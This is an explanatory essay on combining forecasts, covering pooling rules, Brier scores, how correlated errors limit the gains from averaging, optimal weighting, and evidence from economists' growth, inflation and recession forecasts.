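# When pooling forecasts fails because forecasters share evidence and errors

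## What pooling forecasts is and why it usually helps

Pooling forecasts means combining several into one, most simply by averaging them. Economists do this with predictions of growth and unemployment, epidemiologists with the output of different disease models, and election watchers with polls. Pooling usually helps because forecasters miss in different directions, so some of their errors cancel. Errors they share don't cancel, no matter how many forecasters are added.

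The standard illustration is an ox. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton went to a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors had paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 bad ones and worked through the other 787. More than a century later Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and corrected some copying slips. The ox weighed 1,197 lb. The median guess, the one in the middle when all the guesses stand in order, was 1,208 lb. The mean was 1,197 lb, right to the pound. (The uncorrected figures, 1,198 for the ox and 1,207 for the median, are still in circulation, for instance in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* by Dietrich and List (2026).)

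The ox story is a single case, so it proves very little, and people retell it partly because it came out so well. The wider record of pooling is good but less spectacular. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and concludes that pooled forecasts are, on average, substantially more accurate than the forecasts that go into them. It also describes a lasting puzzle, which is that a simple equal-weight average often beats more complex methods that estimate how much weight each forecaster deserves.

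### Forecasts, errors and scores

A forecast of a quantity is a number, such as 1,208 lb or 2.1% growth. A forecast of a yes/no event is a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The panel is the group of people or models whose forecasts are pooled.

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. For a yes/no event, the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast of rain has an error of −0.3 if it rains and +0.7 if it stays dry. Squaring these errors gives 0.09 and 0.49. The Brier score is the average squared error over many questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score, so his scores run from 0 to 2.

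Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by reporting a probability they didn't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 plus 0.3 × 0.49), which is the best possible because lower scores are better. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.30, because the three dry days in ten each add a full point.

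A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability *p* happen a share *p* of the time, so that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but that it fell only about half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more. That forecaster had some information about when it would rain but was overconfident. A forecaster can also be calibrated but uninformative. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

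### Three ways to pool

Take a panel of three who give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95%.

The mean is 75%. The median is 70%, and it would stay at 70% if the third forecaster had said 71% or 99.9%. The median's main advantage is that extreme forecasts have little effect on it. If one of Galton's 787 visitors had written down a million pounds, the mean guess would have risen to more than 2,400 lb and the median would hardly have moved. When no forecast is absurd, the choice between the two matters less. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), the typical error of the pooled forecast, relative to the true value, was 0.20 with the mean and 0.19 with the median. Wang and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on which is better.

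The third method uses log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches certainty. Forecasters like this scale because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and finds a clue that is three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. The odds go from 1 to 3, which is 75%. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength takes the odds to 9, which is 90%. Each clue adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds.

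Pooling by log-odds means converting each probability to log-odds, averaging the results, and converting the average back to a probability. The three forecasts become 0.41, 0.85 and 2.94, and their mean, 1.40, corresponds to a probability of 80%. The 95% forecast has more influence here than in the plain mean, because 95% is a long way from 70% on the log-odds scale.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give similar results when the forecasts are near the middle of the range. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) pool 0.3 and 0.8 and get 0.55 from the mean and 0.57 from log-odds. The results differ much more near the ends, where 1% and 50% pool to 25.5% by the mean and about 9% by log-odds. Neither rule is correct in general, but Tammet and colleagues work out the conditions under which each is exact. The mean is exact when one forecaster's picture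 of the situation is true, each picture is equally likely to be the true one, and each forecast is the right probability if its forecaster's picture is true. Other assumptions lead to other rules, including some that push the pooled probability away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing.

Similarly, Dietrich and List argue that if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale for measuring an earthquake is arbitrary, the mean of several experts' estimates is meaningful only relative to the chosen scale. The median depends only on the order of the estimates, so for the panel above it is 70% whether one uses probabilities or log-odds.

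### Why the mean never does worse than its average member

The case for the mean rests on an identity, which holds for any set of forecasts whatever:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean, so it measures how much the panel disagrees. Neural network researchers call the identity the ambiguity decomposition, and Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues credit it to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby (1994) in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). Social scientists know it as Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem.

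*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives the full derivation. Each member's error is the error of the mean plus the member's distance from the mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over the panel gives the squared error of the mean, plus the variance, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because it contains the sum of the members' distances from their own mean, which is always zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

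Suppose the true value is 100 and the forecasts are 80, 90 and 130. The errors are −20, −10 and +30, and the average of their squares is about 467. The mean forecast is 100, which is exactly right although no individual forecast is, so the variance of the forecasts is also about 467. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean forecast, which is zero.

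Now suppose the forecasts are 120, 130 and 170, each 40 higher than before. The disagreement is still about 467, but the average squared error is now about 2,067. The difference is 1,600, or 40 squared, which is the squared error of the mean forecast, 140. Averaging has removed all of the error that came from disagreement but none of the error from the shared shift.

The second panel shows how weak the guarantee is. Its mean misses by 40, while two of the three forecasters miss by less (20 and 30). The mean beats the "average member" only because the third forecaster misses by 70 and squaring gives large misses more weight. Without squaring, the three miss by 40 on average, the same as the mean. By this measure, the mean beats the average member only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. Wang and colleagues judge that this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend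 to use overlapping information and similar methods.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less error, even though disagreement appears in the identity with a minus sign, because one can't raise the variance independently of the members' average error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the variance more than triples and the squared error of the mean grows more than fortyfold. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' predictions every quarter. They found that when the economists disagreed more about US output, their mean prediction tended to be further off.

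Across 8,650 cases in the same data, the mean was more accurate than most of the panel in 66.8% and more accurate than every member in 1.7%. In one case, 85% of the 39 economists beat the mean because four forecasts were very far off. These results are consistent with the identity, which concerns the average member, not the typical or best one.

For yes/no events the guarantee becomes a statement about Brier scores. Here is the panel of 60%, 70% and 95% again, scored on this one question:

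| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three members' scores | 0.084 | 0.584 |
| Mean (75%) | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Median (70%) | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Mean of log-odds (80%) | 0.039 | 0.643 |

The mean improves on the average member in both columns, as it must. The median does worse than the average member if the event happens, and the mean of log-odds does worse if it doesn't. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the proof for the mean measures errors in probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to averages taken on the log-odds scale. Only the mean of probabilities has this guarantee among the three rules, though it isn't necessarily the best rule over many questions.

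On a single yes/no question, the mean forecast can't beat the best individual forecast, because the outcome counts as either 0% or 100% and the mean is never closer to it than the closest forecast. Over several questions, the mean can beat every forecaster because different forecasters are best on different questions. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave them 90% and 40% while another gave them 40% and 90%. Each forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.185, where lower is better. Their mean forecast is 65% for both events, which scores about 0.12. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters, and the simple mean did at least as well as both members in 66% of them.

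If one member is far better than the rest, though, averaging mostly dilutes that member's forecast. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) covers four collections of software projects. In three of them, pooling effort estimates gave an average error 1.3 to 8.6% below that of the best single estimator, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The fourth included a human estimate that was much more accurate than the three statistical models pooled with it, and pooling clearly reduced accuracy.

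### What independent errors buy

How much the error of a pooled forecast falls as the panel grows depends on whether the forecasters' errors are independent, meaning that knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help you predict another's. Suppose each forecaster's error is the roll of a die minus 3.5, so that errors range from −2.5 to +2.5 and average zero. A typical error (the standard deviation) is then 1.7. If each forecaster rolls a separate die, the typical error of their mean is 0.54 with ten forecasters and 0.17 with a hundred. If all hundred use the same roll, it stays at 1.7.

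In real panels, forecasters' errors are partly private and partly shared. If each forecaster's error is the sum of a private die roll and one roll shared by everyone, averaging shrinks the private part as the panel grows, but the standard deviation of the shared part stays at 1.7 however many people join. The panel may then be no more accurate than a handful of forecasters with unrelated errors. The size of that equally accurate group is called the panel's effective number of forecasters.

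For errors to cancel when forecasts are pooled, they must be unrelated. The forecasts themselves can be related, since two good weather forecasters will both raise their probabilities before a storm. The errors must also centre on zero. If a hundred people separately weigh an ox on a scale that reads 40 lb heavy, their readings will agree closely but will all be about 40 lb too high.

Reia and Fontanari compared real panels of economists with idealised simulated panels, which had the same spread of forecasts but independent errors centred on zero. The simulated panel's mean was closer to the truth than most members' forecasts in 99.8% of cases, against 66.8% for the real panel, and beat every member in 16.3%, against 1.7%. In 85% of cases, the real mean was further from the truth than independent errors centred on zero could plausibly explain.

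Repeated runs of one language model on one question come close to the private dice, because they differ partly by chance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built on such models, reports a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten runs. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain came within the first five runs. After that, there was little chance variation left to average away, and errors common to every run remained.

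Forecasts can depend on one another in five ways. The most general is correlated errors, where over many questions the forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time, for whatever reason. Shared evidence is information that all or most of the panel has used. Several reports have a single source when they look separate but trace back to one person, document or instrument. Forecasters with a shared method may collect their own data and still go wrong together, because they process it under the same assumptions. Herding is moving one's forecast toward those of others simply because others made them, without any new evidence.

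## Correlated errors: how many independent forecasts a panel is worth

Shared evidence, a common method and herding harm a panel's average equally if they produce the same correlation between its members' errors. We can therefore estimate roughly how many independent forecasts a panel is worth from the number of forecasters, *k*, and the correlation between their errors, *r*.

### The error of an average

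Two forecasters answer many questions. Their errors average zero, and both have the same average squared error, *v*, which is therefore also the variance of each forecaster's errors. The covariance is the product of their two errors on each question, averaged over all the questions. It is positive when the forecasters tend to miss on the same side and close to zero when their misses are unrelated. The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √*v*, so their product is *v* and the covariance equals *rv*.

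The error of their mean forecast is half the sum of their errors. Squaring it gives a quarter of the following sum: the first error squared, plus the second error squared, plus twice their product. Over many questions each square averages *v* and the product averages *rv*, so:

mean squared error of the pair's mean = (*v* + *v* + 2*rv*) / 4 = *v*(1 + *r*) / 2

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the expected squared error if their errors are unrelated, but doesn't reduce it if their errors are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the squared error remains.

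The same steps work for *k* forecasters. The squared sum of their errors contains *k* squares, which average *v*, and *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different forecasters' errors, which average *rv*. Dividing by *k*² gives the mean squared error of the mean forecast, and dividing that by *v* compares it with a single forecaster's:

share of the squared error that remains = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

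This equals *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. The second term shrinks toward zero as the panel grows, but the first doesn't depend on *k*, so the squared error never falls below *r* times a single forecaster's. If each error in the dice example is the sum of a private roll and a roll shared by everyone, the shared roll accounts for half of each forecaster's variance, so *r* is 0.5. A panel of ten then has 55% of one forecaster's squared error, a panel of a hundred has 50.5%, and a panel of a million has slightly more than 50%.

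### The effective number and its ceiling

If errors are unrelated, *n* forecasters leave a share 1/*n* of the squared error. To find the effective number of forecasters in a correlated panel, set 1/*n* equal to the share that the panel leaves and solve for *n*:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

As the number of forecasters *k* grows, the number of independent forecasters they are worth approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no panel is worth more than two.

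| Error correlation | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between forecasters' errors, which would be hard to see in a scatter plot, makes a hundred forecasts worth only about nine independent ones. Ignoring correlation also makes the average look more reliable than it is. If a hundred forecasts were independent, their mean would have a tenth of an individual's typical error. If the correlation is 0.5, the mean has about 71% of an individual's typical error, so a margin of error that assumes independence is about seven times too narrow.

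The calculation assumes that errors average zero, so any shared bias, such as that of the scale that reads 40 lb heavy, adds further error.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, gave the first full statement of the result. They calculated how uncertain a decision maker would remain after consulting several experts whose errors follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve for several quantities at once), and how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low". They also found that when sources are positively dependent, the value of their advice can level off well short of the value of knowing the answer, even if the decision maker keeps adding sources. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained the formula geometrically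 and described the benefit it implies from one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) had already found that the pooled distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) points out that the psychologist Robin Hogarth had arrived at an expression of the same form in 1978, while studying how closely a group's mean forecast tracks the truth compared with a typical member's forecast. The correlation in Hogarth's version is between the forecasts themselves.

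In one test of Hogarth's version, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The formula then gives an effective number of about 1.6, which in Hogarth's terms means the group's mean should correlate with the truth about 1.26 times as strongly as a typical member's forecast. Forecasts can be correlated when their errors are not, so the two versions are not interchangeable. Everything below uses correlations between errors.

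### What the record of economists shows

Economists supply some of the best measurements of correlated errors, because they have forecast the same few quantities every quarter for decades. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared four major econometric models of the US economy over 1971–1982. For two measures of output growth, forecast one to four quarters ahead, the 48 correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. If the four models were equally accurate (they were fairly close), they were together worth between 1.03 and 1.16 independent models.

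Four models are too few to show what happens as a panel grows. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) examines this using the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from its start in late 1968 to mid-2023. The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990, and they stay for 15 quarters on average. The paper calculates how accurate the average forecast of *k* participants would have been, for each *k* from 1 to 20, when predicting output growth and inflation one to four quarters ahead.

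Checking every possible group is impractical, since there are more than 100 billion ways to choose 20 people out of 40. Instead, they drew forecasters at random in each quarter, averaged their errors, squared that average, and then averaged the squares over the quarters. They repeated this 30,000 times for each group size and took the mean. Then they chose the value of *r* that best fit the formula to the resulting curve.

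| | Error correlation | Squared error left with 5 forecasters | Squared error left with 15 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0.80 to 0.84 | 84 to 87% | 82 to 85% |
| Inflation | 0.58 to 0.65 | 66 to 72% | 61 to 67% |

The ranges cover the four horizons. With these correlations, a panel of 40 economists is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation.

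The table gives squared errors, so the gain looks even smaller in percentage points. At the shortest horizon, a single economist's typical error for annualised growth is about 4.3 points, and averaging fifteen economists' forecasts reduces it to about 3.9. That improvement is worth having and is free to the survey's user, but fifteen forecasts with unrelated errors would reduce the error to 1.1 points.

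Pooling helps more with inflation than with growth because economists' inflation errors overlap less. Diebold and colleagues think this is because economists use more varied models for inflation. Simple statistical models of short-term US growth are hard to beat, so growth forecasts tend to be similar, but inflation has no such standard. The correlations measure how much economists' errors move together, but not whether economists could have avoided them. They are also averages over more than five decades, and Diebold and colleagues suggest that the correlation might rise in recessions, which they leave to future work.

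They conclude that the gains are largely exhausted with five to ten forecasters. The formula gives the same answer for any panel, not just one of economists. The largest possible gain from pooling is 1 − *r*, and *k* forecasters capture a share 1 − 1/*k* of it, so five forecasters get 80% and ten get 90%, whatever *r* is. Even in a more diverse panel, the eleventh forecaster adds only 1.8% of what the second one added.

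The correlation between forecasters' errors determines how much pooling can reduce error and whether adding more forecasters is worthwhile. Going from 10 forecasters to 100 divides the pooled forecast's squared error by ten if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only about 2% if the correlation is 0.8.

### When some pairs are closer than others

No real panel has the same correlation between every pair of forecasters. Diebold and colleagues formally tested for equal correlations and equal variances and rejected them for both growth and inflation. Yet the formula matched their curves almost perfectly, and they show that it had to.

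The reason is that each point on their curve is an average over all groups of a given size. Across all those groups, every forecaster appears equally often, and so does every pair. The individual variances and covariances therefore enter the total with equal weight, and only their averages matter. The formula holds exactly if *v* is the average variance and *r* is the average covariance divided by the average variance. This is an algebraic identity, so a good fit is no evidence that the correlations are equal. (In a real record it is exact only if everyone answers every time. Economists join and leave the survey, which leaves a tiny discrepancy.)

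Three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each have an error variance of 1. Ana's and Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.9, and Cleo's have a correlation of 0.3 with each of theirs. The average correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives a pair an error variance of 0.75. The actual figures are 0.95 for Ana and Ben, 0.65 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.65 for Ben and Cleo, which average 0.75.

The formula gives the expected result for a randomly chosen group, but it doesn't show which group to choose. When picking two of the three, it's better to include Cleo. Diebold and colleagues similarly point out that a survey of 40 forecasters isn't necessarily too large, even though five get most of the gain on average, because some groups of five do much worse than others and nobody can be sure of drawing a good one.

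Choosing a panel means balancing the forecasters' accuracy against the correlation between their errors, and the right balance depends on the panel's size. The mean squared error of an average of *k* forecasts gives the average variance a weight of 1/*k* and the average covariance a weight of (*k* − 1)/*k*, so covariance matters more as the panel grows. Suppose that one school of forecasters has an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 between members, while a second school has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.5. A panel of four has a lower error if it comes entirely from the first school (0.85 against 0.875), but a panel of five does better if it comes from the second (0.80 against 0.84), and the gap is wider at ten (0.65 against 0.82). *Optimal Forecasting Groups* generalizes this result to panels that mix several types of forecaster, finding that the most accurate type should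 be in the majority in a small group and the type whose members' errors overlap least should be in the majority in a large one.

### When the average loses to its best member

The mean forecast's squared error never exceeds the members' average squared error, but it can easily exceed the best member's. Suppose two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. The simple average has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2 × 1.6)/4 = 2.05. That is lower than the two forecasters' average variance of 2.5, but about twice the first forecaster's variance.

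Unequal weights do better. Give the first forecast a weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*. The variance of the weighted average is

*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 4 + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × 1.6 = 1.8*w*² − 4.8*w* + 4

which is lowest at *w* = 4.8/3.6, or 1.33. The second forecast then gets a weight of −0.33, and the variance of the combination is 0.8. That is better than either forecaster manages alone. The general rule for two forecasts goes back to Bates and Granger (1969): the first forecaster's weight is the second's variance minus the covariance, divided by the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance.

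A negative weight on the second forecast can improve the combined forecast because the gap between the two forecasts is evidence about the error they share. When the first forecaster is 1 point too high, the second tends to be 1.6 points too high. So if the second forecast is above the first, both are probably too high, and if it is below, both are probably too low. In this example, the first forecaster's expected error is a third of the gap. If the first forecasts 2% growth and the second forecasts 3.5%, the first is on average half a point too high, and the best combined forecast is 1.5%, below both.

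The second forecaster is useful here as a guide to the first one's error. That use depends on the correlation, as the same pair shows at different values:

| Error correlation | Variance of the simple average | Best weights | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 2.20 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 0.33 |

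The simple average is less accurate than the first forecaster alone in every row, even with uncorrelated errors, because the second forecaster is so much worse. Correlation widens the gap. With the best weights, the second forecast adds nothing only when the correlation is exactly 0.5, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. At higher correlations it helps again, but with a negative weight.

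The bottom row is suspicious because it implies that two forecasters who make almost the same mistakes are together far more accurate than either alone. At a correlation of 1, the weights would be 2 and −1 and the error would vanish, because the second forecaster's error would always be double the first's. Morrison and Schmittlein warn that the Clemen–Winkler approach gives bizarre results in this region. The arithmetic is right if the correlation and variances are known exactly, but in practice they never are.

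Weights estimated from a short record can make a combined forecast much worse than a simple average. In one quarter, the four models of the US economy that Clemen and Winkler studied predicted growth of 3.3%, 7.4%, 7.6% and 8.5%. Weights calculated from the previous five quarters were 3.36 for the lowest forecast and −2.36 for the highest, which gave a combined forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%, and the simple average would have been 6.7%.

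Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) find in *Too similar to combine?* that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that the estimated weights then vary widely. Most researchers rule out negative weights or set them to zero, which Radchenko and colleagues think has its merits but isn't optimal. Estimation error is one reason theoretically optimal weights often perform worse than expected in practice, a pattern that Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues try to explain in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

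The simple average needs no estimates, and it is also the best weighting when forecasters have equal variances and equal correlations. More generally, as Diebold and colleagues report from work by Graham Elliott and Jie Liao, equal weights are best exactly when each forecaster's variance plus covariances with all the others comes to the same total. Ana, Ben and Cleo don't meet this condition, since their totals are 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6. The best weights are about 26% each for Ana and Ben and 48% for Cleo. Ana and Ben nearly duplicate each other, so together they count roughly as one person. But the best weights only reduce the error variance to 0.64, from 0.67 with equal weights.

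## Telling a shared mistake from a surprise nobody could foresee

The errors of economists forecasting US growth have a correlation of about 0.8, which could happen even if none of them did anything wrong. Forecasts for 2020 made in early 2019 were too high almost everywhere because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. That was a shared surprise, whereas a shared mistake is an error that forecasters could have avoided with the information available at the time. The two look the same in a table of errors, but forecasters can learn to avoid mistakes, while the most they can do about surprises is admit how uncertain they are.

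### Why separate information still gives correlated errors

Suppose someone rolls five dice under a cloth and two forecasters have to predict the total. One peeks at the first die and the other peeks at the second. Each adds 3.5 for every die they haven't seen, which is the best anyone can do with one peek. Each forecaster's error comes from four unseen dice, and three of them are the same for both. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.75, even though they have no information in common and neither has made a mistake.

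The same thing happens with yes/no events. Take two calibrated forecasters who answer many questions, and define three quantities:

- *V* is the variance of the outcomes, which are 1 or 0. It is 0.25 if half the events happen.
- *v* is the variance of each forecaster's probabilities, assumed equal for both. It is zero for someone who gives the same probability every time, and it grows as the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.
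- *c* is the covariance between the two sets of probabilities.

Calibration means that what remains after subtracting the forecast from the outcome averages zero at every level of the forecast. So the outcome is the forecast plus a remainder unrelated to it, and the covariance between forecast and outcome is just the variance of the forecast, *v*. It follows that:

variance of each forecaster's error = *v* − 2*v* + *V* = *V* − *v*

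covariance of the two errors = *c* − *v* − *v* + *V* = *V* − 2*v* + *c*

error correlation = (*V* − 2*v* + *c*) / (*V* − *v*)

Let *V* be 0.25 and *v* be 0.05, as for a forecaster who says about 28% on half the questions and about 72% on the other half. If the two forecasters share no information, *c* is 0 and the correlation is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. This matches the dice example because each forecaster again accounts for a fifth of the variance. If the forecasts are identical, *c* equals *v* and the correlation is 1.

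For these forecasters, the informative part of the scale runs from 0.75 to 1, so we can judge overlap only from where the error correlation falls in that range. Subtracting 0.75 from the error correlation and dividing by 0.25, the width of the range, gives *c*/*v*, the correlation between the forecasts themselves. For example, an error correlation of 0.9 is 60% of the way from 0.75 to 1, so the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6.

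The lower end of the range depends on how much the forecasters know. Here it is for events that happen half the time:

| Typical forecasts | *v* | Brier score | Error correlation if information is wholly separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 28% or 72% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 18% or 82% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

On hard questions, where everyone's forecasts stay near 50%, errors are almost perfectly correlated whatever the forecasters have read. This warning applies equally to correlations between the errors of language models. It also applies to the economists. Diebold and colleagues find that the predictability of US growth effectively vanishes by three quarters ahead, so a high error correlation is what we should expect there. (The formula assumes calibration. Forecasters who add random noise to their probabilities have less correlated errors, which is one way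 that real correlations can fall below the lower end.)

Now suppose there are five forecasters and each peeks at a different die. Every pair still has an error correlation of 0.75, and the average of the five forecasts still has 80% of one forecaster's squared error. But together they have seen every die, so by sharing what they saw they could work out the total exactly and avoid errors that none of them could have foreseen alone.

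### Could anyone have predicted the errors?

Shared errors are a mistake if they could have been predicted from what was known when the forecasts were made. For example, if a panel's inflation forecasts are usually a percentage point too low in the year after oil prices jump, the panel could have added a point to its forecasts after each jump. If nothing known at the time predicts the errors, they were surprises the panel could not have foreseen.

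The simplest test is whether the errors average zero. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran this test on 22 series of US forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a similar survey of large financial institutions. For most series, the average forecast had no detectable bias. The main exception was interest rates, where average forecasts were about half a percentage point too high over a period when rates mostly fell.

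A more searching test uses forecasters' revisions. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) used a regression to test whether the change in a panel's average forecast since the previous survey predicted the new forecast's error. They defined the error as outcome minus forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. If the average has absorbed the news correctly, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that outcomes tend to land above the forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one, so the average moves in the right direction but not far enough.

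For US inflation about a year ahead, the slope was 1.2, meaning that when economists raised their average forecast by one point, inflation tended to come in 1.2 points above the new forecast. The average should have risen by 2.2 points, so it made only about 45% of the needed change. Across 13 variables, the slope averaged close to 0.7 and was significantly positive for eight.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko interpret this apparent shared mistake as a result of limited information. Suppose inflation is heading one point higher than everyone expected, and each forecaster sees a noisy sign of this. Some signs suggest a rise of three points and others a fall of one, but they average a rise of one point. Each forecaster knows that the sign is unreliable and sensibly moves only 40% of the way toward it, so the average forecast rises by 0.4 points. It should have risen by a full point, because noise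 cancels across a large panel, but no forecaster could know that because, as in the dice problem, the information is spread across the panel.

If that were the whole explanation, forecasters' revisions would not predict their own errors. Bordalo and colleagues found that the average underreacted in 17 of their 22 series, which confirms the earlier result, but that the pooled records of individual forecasters showed overreaction in 14. In those 14, when individuals raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall below it. For nominal GDP, the slope was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

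Both can be true at once. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should. In the example above, they would move 60% of the way toward their signal when 40% is justified. The forecaster who saw a rise of three points goes up by 1.8 instead of 1.2, but the average goes up by 0.6, which is still less than one. Each forecaster overreacts to private news but doesn't react at all to what the others have seen. Their revisions give some support for this, since for every series, in most quarters, fewer than 80% of forecasters moved the same way.

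Noise in the data could produce the individual result, because a figure that is too high by accident raises the revision and lowers the error at the same time. Bordalo and colleagues therefore used the revision at one horizon to predict the error at another, and still found overreaction. But individuals underreacted on unemployment and short-term interest rates, which the theory doesn't explain. The economist Jeff Fuhrer found that underreaction was the most robust feature of individual answers in the same US survey, a European counterpart and a survey of consumers.

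If Bordalo and colleagues are right, averaging removes much of the error in individual forecasts, because those mistakes are largely private, but it also makes the pooled forecast sluggish, an error that few of the forecasters make themselves.

A more serious objection to the test is that its slope of 1.2 comes from decades of data that a forecaster in 1985 didn't have. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, doubt that professionals who read the news every day are short of information. In their account, forecasters don't know which model of the economy is true and have to learn it as they go. Their artificial forecasters, who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability as US data became available, made the same predictable errors in forecasting interest rates and growth as real forecasters did.

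The artificial forecasters started in 1951 believing that interest rates rarely stay far from normal for long, which was reasonable after generations of a gold or silver standard. Rates then rose for three decades and fell for nearly four, and a forecaster who expects a return to normal errs in the same direction for years. In simulations where Farmer and colleagues knew the true model, their forecasters were still far from it after 70 years of learning. Forecasters learn much faster when a pattern repeats often, as daily and yearly weather cycles do.

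So a researcher looking back can find a pattern in errors that nobody could have predicted at the time. A fairer test would estimate the correction using only the data available at each date, then check whether it improves the next forecast. Farmer and colleagues cite work by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its later forecasts worse, even though those revisions cause the forecasts to fail the usual test.

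### Recessions that economists did not foresee

In *How accurate are private sector forecasts?* (2001), Loungani examined growth forecasts for a large number of countries from 1989 to 1998. He had already published the main figures in a newspaper article, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (2000). A year ahead, private forecasters had predicted two of the 60 recessions that occurred around the world in the 1990s. Seven months ahead, they still missed two thirds.

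*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the count to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). It uses the average of private forecasts for each country.

| Average private forecast made in | Recessions predicted (of 153) | Recessions missed | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) |
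|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

Missing 148 of 153 recessions isn't evidence of a mistake, because the count includes only years that turned out badly, when forecasts were bound to be too high. Likewise, a forecast of 3.5, the average roll of a fair die, is too high whenever the die comes up 1.

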